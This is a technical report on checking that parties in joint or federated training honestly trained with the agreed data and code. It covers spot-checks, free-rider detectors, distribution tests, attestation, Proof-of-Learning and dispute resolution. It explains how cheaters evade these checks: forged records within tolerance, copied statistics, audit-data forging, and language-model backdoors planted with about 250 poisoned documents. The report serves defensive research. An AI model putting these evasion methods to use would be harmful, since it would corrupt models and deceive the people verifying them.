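On the cat and dog classifier, 22 of the 45 runs with 10% fabricated (49%) passed the spot-check, compared with the 35% predicted by the formula. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment and did not catch it, although the formula assumes that every fabricated segment drawn is caught. This was the segment in which the scientist stopped training, and 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. Its error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

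Some calculations for this network do not repeat exactly on graphics processors, so the verifiers' tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment can pass even if its end point is off by most of the distance the segment covered. An attacker who alters each segment only slightly could stay well within that tolerance.

### What the statistics achieved alone

A verifier without saved weights can use only the statistics. At the original settings, the statistics scored 0.28, 0.41 and 0.32 on the three networks. The Anomaly Transformer rejected almost nothing, so almost all detections came from the effective signal. Nguyen and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds for each network, keeping false rejections below 5%, and tested them with a seed they had not used for the adjustment. This produced the scores of 0.43 to 0.61 in the table.

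The adjusted Anomaly Transformer helped on the particle data, where it caught poisoned labels. Two standard anomaly detectors performed almost as well as SciCheck's statistical layer once they also had the effective-signal check.

The 5% limit did not hold for new verifiers, which rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on the three networks, mostly because one verifier per network had an unusual reference run. The outliers among the 50 language models suggest that larger models have this problem too. Nguyen and colleagues propose calibrating on several reference runs, which would multiply the computation needed.

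The length of the reference run also mattered. The verifier had only 30% of the scientist's training data, and in the main experiment it trained for as many steps as the scientist. When it trained for as many epochs instead, and so took fewer steps, the effective-signal check wrongly rejected 8.9% of honest runs on the particle data, up from none. The parties would have to agree on such details in the blueprint.

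MLPerf, a contest that measures how fast computers can train standard models, already compares whole runs with a reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers adjusted the results of runs that needed fewer epochs than the reference run with the same hyperparameters. Entrants repeated each training run to allow for chance. In the 2.0 edition, according to Dell, they did so between five and 40 times, depending on the task. The comparison is meant to keep the contest fair and covers only the speed of learning, so it would not reveal a backdoor.

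### Why copied statistics pass

The statistics failed completely against fabricated runs. In the experiment, the cheating scientist trained honestly for a while and then filled the rest of the record with slightly varied copies of earlier snapshots. The copies differed enough that the rule against repeated snapshots never fired.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether any of three anomaly detectors could rank fabricated runs as more unusual than honest ones. Given one random run of each kind, the detectors ranked them correctly with a probability of at most 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The two groups of scores overlapped so much that changing the threshold would not help. The same detectors could detect other attacks. On the particle data, for example, the Anomaly Transformer ranked poisoned runs above honest ones with a probability of 0.98.

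The detectors fail because the copied statistics describe real training, but from a different time. A scientist could also train one model honestly, submit its statistics and hand over a different model. Scientists report all these statistics themselves, so the detectors can catch only someone who reports them truthfully, such as a scientist whose program has a fault.

The verifier could close part of this gap by recalculating the statistics of each re-run segment and comparing them with the submitted ones. SciCheck does not yet do this, nor does it check that the saved segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. Without that second check, a scientist could save segments from an honest run and submit the weights from a different run. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would fix this with little extra work.

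### Why a single tampered segment usually escapes

The spot-check is good at finding widespread cheating because any draw is likely to hit a tampered segment. If the scientist tampers with only one segment, the verifier has to draw that segment to catch it. The particle-data runs had about 660 segments and the cat and dog runs had 83, so ten draws would include the bad segment with a probability of only 1.5% or 12%. This probability rises only in proportion to the number of draws, so the verifier would have to re-run 95% of the training to find one bad segment with 95% probability.

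Skipping one segment saves an attacker little computing time, but tampering with one segment might be enough to plant a backdoor. The data poisoning in the experiment was much easier to find than such a change because it affected every segment. With 10% of the rows corrupted, an average batch of 128 contained about 13 corrupted rows. The experiments did not cover an attacker who poisons only a handful of rows, which would alter fewer segments and change each of them less.

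### Costs and conditions

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once. For the medium-sized particle classifier, one training run took 25 seconds and verification took 52 seconds. Re-running the ten segments took only 0.4 of those 52 seconds, and the reference run and the Anomaly Transformer took almost all the rest.

The spot-check needs the reference run only to set its tolerance. A few honest segments might be enough for that, although the verifiers in the experiments always trained a full reference run. Several submissions under the same blueprint can share one reference run, as they did in the experiment. By publishing one hash per epoch, the scientist could delete most of the saved weights early, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

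SciCheck's largest model had about 500,000 parameters, while the smallest of the 50 language models had 14 million. Each type of network used only one dataset. None of the attackers designed their records to pass the spot-check, and Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger. They also assumed the verifier was honest. A dishonest verifier could approve a friend's run without checking it properly, or set a tolerance that a rival's run would fail.

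The results support re-running a random sample when the parties can agree on a blueprint and the verifier can use the same data. They give little reason to add a full reference run and a statistical judge, except as a first screen when nobody has saved the weights.

### Free-riders in federated learning

In federated learning, the server does not have the clients' data, so it cannot expose free-riders by re-running their work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first study of them. It considers free-riders who send random numbers, and cleverer ones who calculate how the shared model changed in the previous round and send that change back as their update. Since the model changes little from one round to the next, this fake update resembles an honest one, and a test of the model's accuracy would show no harm.

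The STD-DAGMM detector compares the updates from one round with each other. A neural network compresses each update and tries to reconstruct it. A statistical model then calculates how unlikely the combination of the compressed version, the reconstruction error and the standard deviation of the update's entries is. The reconstruction error alone could mislead. In one test, the free-rider had the smallest error of all, probably because its random numbers were so small that they were easy to reconstruct.

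With one free-rider among 100 clients, STD-DAGMM gave the free-rider the highest score, even when it had added noise to its echo. With 20 free-riders, no threshold separated all of them from the honest clients. All these tests used handwritten digits and a small network, and the free-riders cheated in every round without coordinating.

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) proved in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that training can still converge to the honest clients' model while free-riders disguise their updates. A good final model is therefore not evidence that every client contributed.

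STD-DAGMM has done worse in more recent tests. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) tested it on ten clients, one of which trained honestly for two rounds and then stopped. STD-DAGMM's F1 reached 0.98 in one setting but was only 0.075 in another, where the free-rider sent back the shared model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because STD-DAGMM has to learn beforehand what honest updates look like, and Nakamura redistributed the data among the clients between that stage and the test.

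Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF, compares clients with a reference pattern for cheating. Each client reports how often each weight in one layer changed by more than the average during its local training. The server knows how the shared model changed in the last round, so it can calculate the pattern that echoing that change would produce and look for clients that match it. It also compares the clients' patterns with each other, which catches cruder fakes.

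The two comparisons complement each other. On a dataset about people's incomes, comparing clients with each other found none of the disguised echoes, while comparing them with the simulated echo found 99.6%. But the comparison between clients found all the free-riders who sent the shared model back with random noise, while the comparison with the simulated echo found none of them. Used together, the two comparisons reached an average F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings.

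The detector wrongly flagged more honest clients when no free-rider was present. It flagged 8.8% of them per round on the income data and 9.7% on a set of small photographs, compared with less than 2% on both when there was a free-rider. This is probably because the method looks for a group that stands apart, and without a real outlier it sometimes picks out honest clients whose data are a little unusual.

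Leaving flagged clients out of the average for one round changed the model's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Using the flags to withhold payment would be harder to justify, because an honest client could expect about eight false accusations over the 80 rounds of the photograph experiment.

S2-WEF also shares the main weakness of SciCheck's statistics, because the clients calculate the patterns themselves. Nakamura leaves open how to stop a client that trains honestly at first, learns what its genuine patterns look like and then forges them. One suggestion is to choose the layer at random, so that the client would have to prepare forgeries for many layers, which could take more work than honest training.

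## Experiments on checking the distribution of a node's data

Re-running a segment of training exposes poisoned data only if the verifier re-runs it on clean data. If a node poisons its data before committing to them, the verifier repeats the same harmful training and finds no discrepancy. The parties then have to examine the data directly. They can compare the distribution of the node's data with proportions agreed beforehand, or with a reference sample that a trusted party has drawn from the same population.

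### Counting labels

Suppose a node has agreed that 20% of its records carry a certain label, and an auditor draws 10,000 of the node's records at random. If the node is honest, the label's share of the sample varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. An auditor who rejects nodes whose share falls outside 19.2–20.8% will reject about 5% of honest nodes. If poisoning has moved 1% of all records from other labels to this one, the true share is 21%, and the auditor will catch the node about 70% of the time. If it has moved only 0.5%, the auditor will catch the node about 24% of the time.

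If a node relabels equal numbers of records in both directions, each label's share stays the same, so counting labels cannot detect the change, however large the sample. Counting labels also misses changes to the inputs, such as altered ages or pixel values.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares all the values of one numerical feature. Let F(x) be the share of the node's records with a value of at most x, and G(x) the same share in the reference sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

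D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all values x.

If 43% of a hospital's patients are under 50, compared with 40% in the reference sample, then D is at least 0.03. When two samples of n records come from the same population, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance about 5% of the time. With 10,000 records in each sample, this threshold is about 0.019.

Now let a share ε of the node's records be poisoned. If F₀ is the curve of its clean records and H the curve of the poisoned ones, the node's overall curve is

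F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, so F − F₀ = ε(H − F₀).

Both H and F₀ lie between 0 and 1, so poisoning moves the curve by at most ε at any point. Poisoning 1% of the records adds at most 0.01 to the gap, about half the threshold, so the test will flag the node only if random variation adds the rest. The test therefore normally misses poisoning well below 2%.

An attacker rarely comes near the maximum shift of ε, which requires poisoned values at or beyond one end of the honest range. If all the poisoned records have the median value, the curve moves by only ε/2, and the poisoned share must reach 3.8% before the shift alone equals the threshold. If the attacker changes only the labels, the feature curves do not move.

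Adding records lowers the threshold slowly, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of n. A threshold of 0.001, which could at best reveal a poisoned share of 0.1%, requires about 3.7 million records in each sample.

### Many tests at once

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test covers one feature at a time, and a medical record may have a hundred. If an auditor runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level, an honest node passes all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an auditor who flags any node that fails a test would flag more than 99% of honest nodes. Real features are correlated, as height and weight are, so the actual figure would be lower, but it would fall to 5% only if all 100 tests always agreed.

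The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 100 tests then runs at the 0.05% level, and the chance of flagging an honest node stays at or below 5% however the features are related. The correction also reduces the tests' power. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold for 10,000 records rises from 0.019 to 0.029. In the label example, the auditor's chance of catching the node that moved 1% of its records drops from 70% to 17%. To restore the 70% chance, the auditor would need about 26,000 records instead of 10,000.

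Adding nodes raises the threshold further, but more slowly. If 1,000 nodes face 100 tests each and the parties want at most a 5% chance of any false accusation, the threshold becomes 0.039. The parties could also choose five important features beforehand and test only those. With a 5% error rate for each node, the threshold is then only 0.023, but an attacker who learns which five features are tested can poison the data through the other 95.

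Even 100 tests can miss a change in how features relate to each other if each test checks only one feature. For example, a node could shuffle blood pressures among its patients without changing the distribution of any feature.

### Checking data that stay private

All these tests assume that the auditor can draw records. In federated learning, the node may refuse to show any, and if it calculates its own statistics, it can report values that will pass. To address this, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) proposed property attestation in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*. The verifier infers a property of the data from the trained model and uses cryptography when the inference is too uncertain.

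The verifier needs the model's weights and a dataset of its own from the same population. To check whether half the people in the node's data are women, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many training sets from its own data, with shares of women ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.
2. It trains "shadow models" on these sets, using the same kind of network as the node. Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 of them for each dataset.
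3. It takes the weights of each shadow model's first layer, where earlier research had found the clearest traces of such proportions.
4. It trains a classifier to distinguish weights from models with the required share from all the others. The classifier ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary.
5. It applies the classifier to the first layer of the node's model and accepts or rejects the claim.

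Duddu and colleagues usually accepted shares within one step of the required value, because neighbouring shares were hard to tell apart. The table shows some of their results. The equal error rate is the classifier's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject models at the same rate; guessing would give 50%. In the last column, the verifier has set the classifier to accept 5% of the models that lack the property.

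| Property of the training data | Required value (accepted range) | Equal error rate | Honest models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women, census records | 0% (exact) | 0% | 100% |
| Share of women, census records | 50% (40–60%) | 41% | 13% |
| Share of white people, census records | 50% (40–60%) | 42% | 10% |
| Share of girls and women, hand X-rays | 30% (20–40%) | 2% | 99% |
| Share of girls and women, hand X-rays | 50% (40–60%) | 21% | 53% |
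| Average number of links per paper, citation network | 12 (11–13) | 19% | 61% |

The method recognised extreme proportions perfectly in the census data but was close to guessing for balanced ones, which a regulator would probably ask for most often. It often could not tell a balanced dataset from one whose share was 20 percentage points or more away, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 10,000 records can reveal a shift of a few points.

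A dishonest node could also tamper with the evidence. Duddu and colleagues tested a node that slightly altered its model's first layer to imitate the required property, then retrained the other layers to recover the lost accuracy. On the citation network, the classifier accepted every such model. After they added altered models to its training, it rejected all of them on the citation network but still accepted up to 35% on the census data. They tested the improved classifier on the same kind of alteration it was trained on, so a different kind might succeed more often.

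The cryptographic fallback is secure two-party computation. The node splits each number x in its data into two shares that add up to x in modular arithmetic, where results wrap around as on a clock. Each share alone looks random. The node sends one share to each of two servers, which jointly count the records without either seeing the data. The servers then train a model on the same shares, so the node cannot pass the check with one dataset and train on another. This check makes no statistical errors, but it depends on the two servers following the protocol and not pooling their shares.

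Counting took less than two seconds and about ten megabytes of communication. Training a network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units on the census data took 18 to 35 minutes and up to 1.4 terabytes of communication. The ordinary shadow models for the same data took about three seconds each. Duddu and colleagues therefore reserved the cryptography for disputed cases. If the verifier sets the classifier to accept few false claims, rejected honest nodes can appeal. If the verifier sets it to reject few honest nodes, a random sample of accepted nodes undergoes the full check.

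### When the node has seen the audit data

A reference sample also loses its value if the node can study it first. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its model is accurate or fair. The company commits to its model and sometimes to its training data, keeping both secret. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The statement might be that the committed model classifies at least 95% of the auditor's records correctly.

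Such a proof is sound for the audited records. Extending it to everyone else's records assumes that the audit data are independent of the model, which is false if the company sees the data before it commits to the model. Luck and colleagues found that at least six of nine published schemes were vulnerable to this problem, some because they allow audits on public datasets.

A company that knows the audit records can assemble training data that trains a model to treat those records correctly and others differently. Luck and colleagues call this data forging. The company runs the agreed program unaltered, so the hashes of the code and data match, and a verifier who re-ran the training on the committed data would get the same model.

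Luck and colleagues tested neural networks on employment data from a large US census survey. Over ten runs, the networks correctly classified an average of 88.8% of the audit records but only 69.8% of held-out records from the same source. The effect was stronger with decision trees, which sort records by a series of yes-or-no questions and can easily memorise individual records. One tree passed an audit with 99% accuracy but achieved only about 30% on fresh records. Luck and colleagues have a proof for decision trees but describe the neural network results as preliminary. They chose a shallow network with very wide layers to encourage memorisation, so the gap may be smaller in other networks.

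Luck and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect forged training data by comparing them with the audit sample. They used Welch's t-test, which compares means, and Levene's test, which compares the spread of values, on one feature at a time at the 5% level. The tests flagged none of the forged datasets, although they should flag about 5% of honest datasets by chance.

The forged data matched the audit sample better than honest data did. For age, education and military status, Welch's statistic averaged between 0.50 and 0.95 for honest training data and between 0.003 and 0.18 for forged data. Honest samples differ from each other by chance, but a forger who works from the audit sample can reproduce its averages almost exactly. An auditor could also reject matches that are too good, because two honest samples produce a statistic below 0.02 only about 1.6% of the time. But Luck and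 colleagues point out that the forger can make the match less exact so that it looks more natural, at a somewhat higher risk of failing the accuracy audit.

They also proved that forged data can come arbitrarily close to the audit sample on any statistic, such as a mean or standard deviation, that depends on the proportions in a histogram and hardly changes when one record is added. They did not try the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but the curves it compares can be calculated from a fine histogram, so it would probably be no better at detecting forged data.

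### Committing before the audit

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to change the order of events. The company commits to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh records at random, and the company proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ. With n fresh records, the probability that the measured rate is off by δ or more is at most

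2e^(−2nδ²).

For 10,000 records and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.1%. A model with a true error rate above t + 0.04 would therefore almost never pass, however the company had trained it. The guarantee covers average performance on ordinary data, so a model with a rarely triggered backdoor could still pass.

The auditor gains more by testing the committed model on fresh records than by comparing those records with the training data. Suppose a forger has matched the averages of an old audit sample of 1,000 records, and the forged training set is much larger than that. The forged averages then differ from the population's only by the sampling error of 1,000 honest records. A t-test against 1,000 fresh records would flag a given feature about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for honest data. With 10,000 fresh records, it would flag the feature about 55% of the time.

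Each audit uses up its data because the company sees the records and could prepare for them next time. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new records for each audit, hiding the records with secure computation, or auditing continuously on real users' data, all of which add cost.

Some properties do not depend on an audit sample. A certificate of differentially private training, for example, rests on the assumption that each person's data appear only once in the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that every person sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key, and that the company prove that each record carries a different person's signature. They leave an efficient version to future research. In joint training, signatures from the original sources would also make it harder for a node to invent records, but they would not help if the source itself was malicious.

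### How little poison is enough

Whether a detection limit of about 2% is good enough depends on how much poison an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had long used the percentage, which implied that larger datasets were safer. The team trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets that grew with the models from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size tested. The team saw the same pattern when it poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

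Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set contains 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold to fall that low, each of the two samples being compared would need about 4 trillion documents, about 15,000 times as many as the training set contains. Even for the smallest training set, with 6 million documents, each sample would need about 2 billion.

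Dividing the data among nodes makes the poisoned documents only slightly easier to detect. Suppose 100 nodes hold equal shares of the largest training set, and one node holds all 250 poisoned documents. About one in 10,000 of that node's 2.6 million documents is then poisoned. The test would need 400 million documents in each sample, over 150 times as many as the node has. If several colluding nodes split the 250 documents, the poisoned fraction of each node's data is even smaller.

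An auditor would do better to look for individual poisoned documents than for a shift in the distribution. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. For the node with 2.6 million documents, that is about 31,000. This works only if the auditor can recognise a poisoned document on sight. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 31 clean documents in a sample that contained about three poisoned ones.

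Souly and colleagues studied backdoors. An attacker who wants to damage the model's general accuracy usually has to corrupt far more data, as the relabelled circles in the sketch experiment showed. Tests of label shares could easily reveal tampering on that scale if the auditor knew what each client's shares should be.

### What a model remembers of its training data

The tests so far compare a dataset with a reference, but they don't establish whether the node trained on the dataset it showed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for evidence of this in the model itself in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a set of weights.

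One of their methods uses the fact that a model overfits to examples it has just processed. Its loss on them is lower than on similar examples it has not yet seen, but the difference fades as training continues. The trainer submits an ordered list of the training data and saved weights from several points in the run. At each point, the verifier compares the loss on examples listed shortly before that point with the loss on examples listed for later. If the trainer skipped some of the declared data or replaced them with other data, the loss on those declared examples does not show the expected dip.

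Choi and colleagues combined this with a way for the trainer to commit verifiably to a random seed before training, so that the trainer cannot try many seeds and keep the most convenient one. In their experiments, these procedures caught all the attacks then known from research on Proof-of-Learning, the earlier scheme from which SciCheck took its spot-checks, though those attacks were not designed to evade the memory test.

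The method is much less effective at detecting data that the trainer secretly added. Suppose a node trains on every declared example in the declared order but also adds 250 poisoned documents. The model still shows memorization of each declared example shortly after processing it, so the verifier finds every expected dip. The poisoned documents leave dips too, but the verifier does not know which documents to test. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) accordingly reports low detection rates for added data with this method.

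Checking is easier when the verifier suspects something specific. If a verifier suspects that a node trained on questions from a public exam, the verifier can measure the model's loss on those questions. A verifier cannot test for a backdoor this way, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

### Honest nodes with unusual data

A two-sample test checks only whether two samples come from the same population, and many honest nodes draw their data from a different population than the reference sample. A children's hospital, for example, fails any comparison of its patients' ages with a national sample. Collecting more data makes the problem worse. With a million records on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold falls to 0.0019, so the test will almost always reject an honest node whose cumulative distribution differs from the reference by 0.005, even though such a small difference may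 not affect the model. The lower bounds on heterogeneity imply that no check on the numbers alone can always distinguish such a node from an attacker.

The parties can instead agree on a tolerance τ, the largest real difference they will accept, and reject a node only if D exceeds τ plus the allowance for chance. With τ = 0.05 and 10,000 records on each side, the limit is about 0.069. This protects honest nodes whose curves differ from the reference by up to 0.05, but an attacker whose clean data match the reference can poison 5% of its records and stay within the tolerance.

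A single tolerance for all nodes has to be wide enough to include the most unusual honest node. For the clients in the sketch experiment, it would have to allow anything from about 2% to 22% circles. A client with 21% circles could then relabel almost nine in ten of them without leaving the permitted range.

Separate terms for each node are much stricter. Suppose this client declares before training that 21% of its sketches are labelled as circles, and the parties allow a deviation of three percentage points in a random sample of 1,000 sketches. An honest client fails about 2% of the time. If the client has relabelled a third of its circles, the share falls to 14% and the audit detects the change almost every time, but if it has relabelled only a tenth, the audit detects it about 23% of the time.

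A dishonest client can declare whatever shares suit it, so somebody has to judge whether the declared shares are plausible. For the children's hospital, an admissions register or figures from another children's hospital would be a better reference than the national sample. The parties can also agree to investigate further when a node fails the test, before anyone excludes it. The secure count that Duddu and colleagues used for appeals took seconds and would let a node prove its declared shares without revealing any records.

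## Experiments on checking that the agreed code was run

A node whose data pass every test can still train on them with the wrong program. A matching hash of its program files shows only that the node has the agreed files, not that it ran them. The parties need evidence that the agreed program produced the update they received.

### Committing to the whole procedure

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes how a trainer can commit to everything that determines the result of a run. The trainer hashes the architecture, the initial weights, the training program with its settings, every training example, and the order in which the program used the examples. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, repeats this until a single hash remains, and signs that top hash. To show later that an example belonged to the run, the trainer reveals the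 example and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the top. For a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes.

The verifier can quickly check the signature, the path and the data, but these checks only confirm what the trainer declared. To find out whether the declared procedure produced the final weights, the verifier has to repeat the training and compare the results. If that takes too much computation, the verifier can re-run a random sample of the transitions between saved weights, as in SciCheck's spot-check. In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of 2,500 transitions. A trainer who falsified five of the 2,500 would escape detection 90% of the time.

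Berghoff points out that a trainer can hide a lot of training in a single transition between checkpoints by declaring the usual number of steps but taking many more, all on poisoned data. The verifier could focus on transitions with unusually large weight changes, but the trainer could then spread the change over several neighbouring ones. Only re-running a transition can confirm how many steps it contained.

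Even a complete re-run does not show that the committed data were clean. Berghoff thought the methods then available for detecting poisoned data were too unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation uses a processor to report what software a machine loaded, so the verifier does not have to repeat the node's work. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the processor stores these hashes where later software cannot overwrite them. On request, the processor signs the hashes together with a random number from the verifier, which prevents the node from reusing an old report. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the agreed code. The training program can include a hash of its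 update in the signed report, which ties the update to that program.

Some server processors from Intel and AMD also encrypt a protected program's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. Nvidia offers a similar protected mode on recent data-centre chips.

The report describes the software as it was when loaded, so the hashes remain correct even if an attacker later takes control of the program through a flaw in it. The report also doesn't cover the training data unless the program hashes the data while reading it.

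A bigger problem for joint training is that every operator has physical access to its own machine. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000, connected between a processor and its memory, to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Anyone with such a key can falsely certify that a program ran. Intel and AMD say their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. Attestation is therefore better suited to rented machines in a guarded data centre than to servers kept by organisations that distrust each other.

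### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a check that needs no special hardware. They designed it so that a company could prove it had trained a disputed model, and so that a model's owner could check the work of untrusted machines that trained part of it.

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples were in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then takes these steps:

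1. It tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the distribution that the prover named, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each layer. A prover who started from an existing model must supply a training record for that model as well.
2. For every epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and selects the Q stretches with the largest movements.
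3. It loads the weights from the start of each selected stretch, checks the hashes of the recorded batches and repeats the k training steps.
4. It accepts the stretch if its own end point is within a distance δ of the recorded one.

The first check stops a thief from presenting someone else's finished model as a lucky starting point. Jia and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers and found it very sensitive. At least one layer failed the check after an average of seven training steps in the smaller model and after a single step in the larger one, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

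The second step, checking the largest updates, is more questionable. Jia and colleagues chose these because honest updates tend to be small, so they expected a shortcut to show up as a large one. But this makes the selection predictable, and Berghoff warns that an attacker who knows in advance which updates the verifier will check can hide changes in the others without risk. Choosing the updates at random after the prover has committed to the record avoids this problem.

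The checkpoints also require storage. Saving a model with 2 billion four-byte weights after each of 200 epochs takes 1.6 terabytes in total. Most developers save checkpoints anyway, though they may not keep them all.

The verifier also needs the data for every stretch it repeats. If it re-runs a share c of each epoch, the share of the dataset it can expect to see over E epochs is

1 − (1 − c)^E.

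Re-running 1% of each epoch in a 200-epoch run would reveal about 87% of the data, so a hospital could not use this check and keep its records private. For a language model trained in a single pass over its data, the check would reveal about 1%.

### Why honest machines disagree

The verifier can't demand identical weights and set δ to zero, because computers round every result, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

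A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small processing units and combines the partial results in an order that can differ between chips, and sometimes between runs on the same chip. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny but grow as training continues.

Jia and colleagues measured this effect by repeating the training of a small image classifier from the same initial weights with the same batches. They compared the resulting error with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points:

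| What the verifier repeated | Error as a share of the distance between independent models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from the recorded weights | 0.1% |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 96% |
| The whole run, using operations designed to be repeatable | 57% |

Repeating the full training run produced weights almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated model. The repeatable operations slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. With a larger classifier, they did not reduce the error, probably because the randomness came mainly from another source.

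The tolerance for a stretch of training must be above the error that honest training produces but well below the distance between unrelated models. Shorter stretches allow a smaller tolerance but require more checkpoints.

### How records can be forged

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training, because a forger who works backwards from the final weights has to compute at least one gradient for every step it reconstructs.

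Other researchers soon found ways to produce passing records with less computation. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, count successful attacks from 2022 and 2023 and write that nobody had yet fixed the weakness. Several of Proof-of-Learning's designers contributed to the 2023 work.

A forger can pass this check without reproducing real training, by producing a record in which each selected stretch ends within the tolerance δ of the point the verifier reaches. The tolerance is meant for rounding differences, but it accepts any other difference of the same size. The prover also declares the training settings, which affect what the verifier recomputes. The original argument about how much computation forgery requires does not cover a record that exploits both the tolerance and the declared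 settings.

In joint training, forgery would be harder if the parties agreed on the settings before the run, so that a node could not choose them to suit its record. It would also be harder if they controlled the rounding, which would let them make the tolerance much smaller or remove it.

### Resolving a dispute by repeating one operation

Gensyn's *Verde* removes the need to tolerate small numerical differences between machines. Gensyn runs a network in which strangers rent out computers, from laptops to data centres, for training. Its RepOps library fixes the order of the additions inside operations such as matrix multiplication, so honest machines of different types produce exactly the same bits. Any difference then means that someone has deviated from the agreed code or made an error.

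A trainer in this system stores and hashes checkpoints as it works, and a verifier checks the result. If the two disagree, a neutral referee decides who is right without repeating the whole run:

1. The trainer and verifier agree on the starting point but not on the final weights, so there must be a first step at which their results part.
2. They can find it by comparing hashes at the halfway point. If these match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeated halving locates one step among 100,000 in 17 comparisons.
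3. They search within that step in the same way for the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication.
4. The referee performs that single operation on the agreed inputs and compares the output with both answers.

According to Gensyn, the result is correct as long as at least one verifier is honest. This is a weaker condition than the honest majority required for comparing updates from different data, because the referee can calculate the right answer itself. However, the method mostly saves computation for the referee. A verifier has to repeat the work to discover that a result is wrong, so one full check roughly doubles the computation. If trainers rarely cheat, verifiers may lose interest in checking unless someone pays them.

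*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a different method, called "optimistic" because a client accepts the result unless an auditor objects. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and regularly rounds the results to the required precision, which removes most small differences between machines. Values close to a rounding boundary can still differ. For instance, one machine may get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

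Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The method requires slower, high-precision arithmetic and storage for the rounding decisions. The auditor should follow a recorded decision only if its own value is also close to the rounding boundary. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could use the record to alter results.

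### Giving the same task to several nodes

The parties can also catch altered code by sending the same task to several nodes and comparing the updates they return. If two honest nodes use the same weights, batch and program, their updates should match exactly or within a small rounding tolerance. Unlike a comparison of updates computed on different data, this check does not have to allow for differences between the nodes' data.

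Suppose ten of 100 nodes collude and the coordinator assigns each task to randomly chosen nodes. The table shows how often the colluding nodes can decide the outcome.

| Nodes per task | Computation needed | How the coordinator decides | Tasks that colluding nodes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | Investigates any difference | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3 times | Accepts the majority answer | 2.6% |
| 5 | 5 times | Accepts the majority answer | 0.7% |

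When two nodes run each task, the coordinator can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which node is at fault. A third node usually resolves the disagreement, though a malicious pair can then outvote an honest node. Repeating only the disputed tasks takes much less computation than running every task three times.

Like re-execution, redundancy is out of reach for hospitals that keep their records private.

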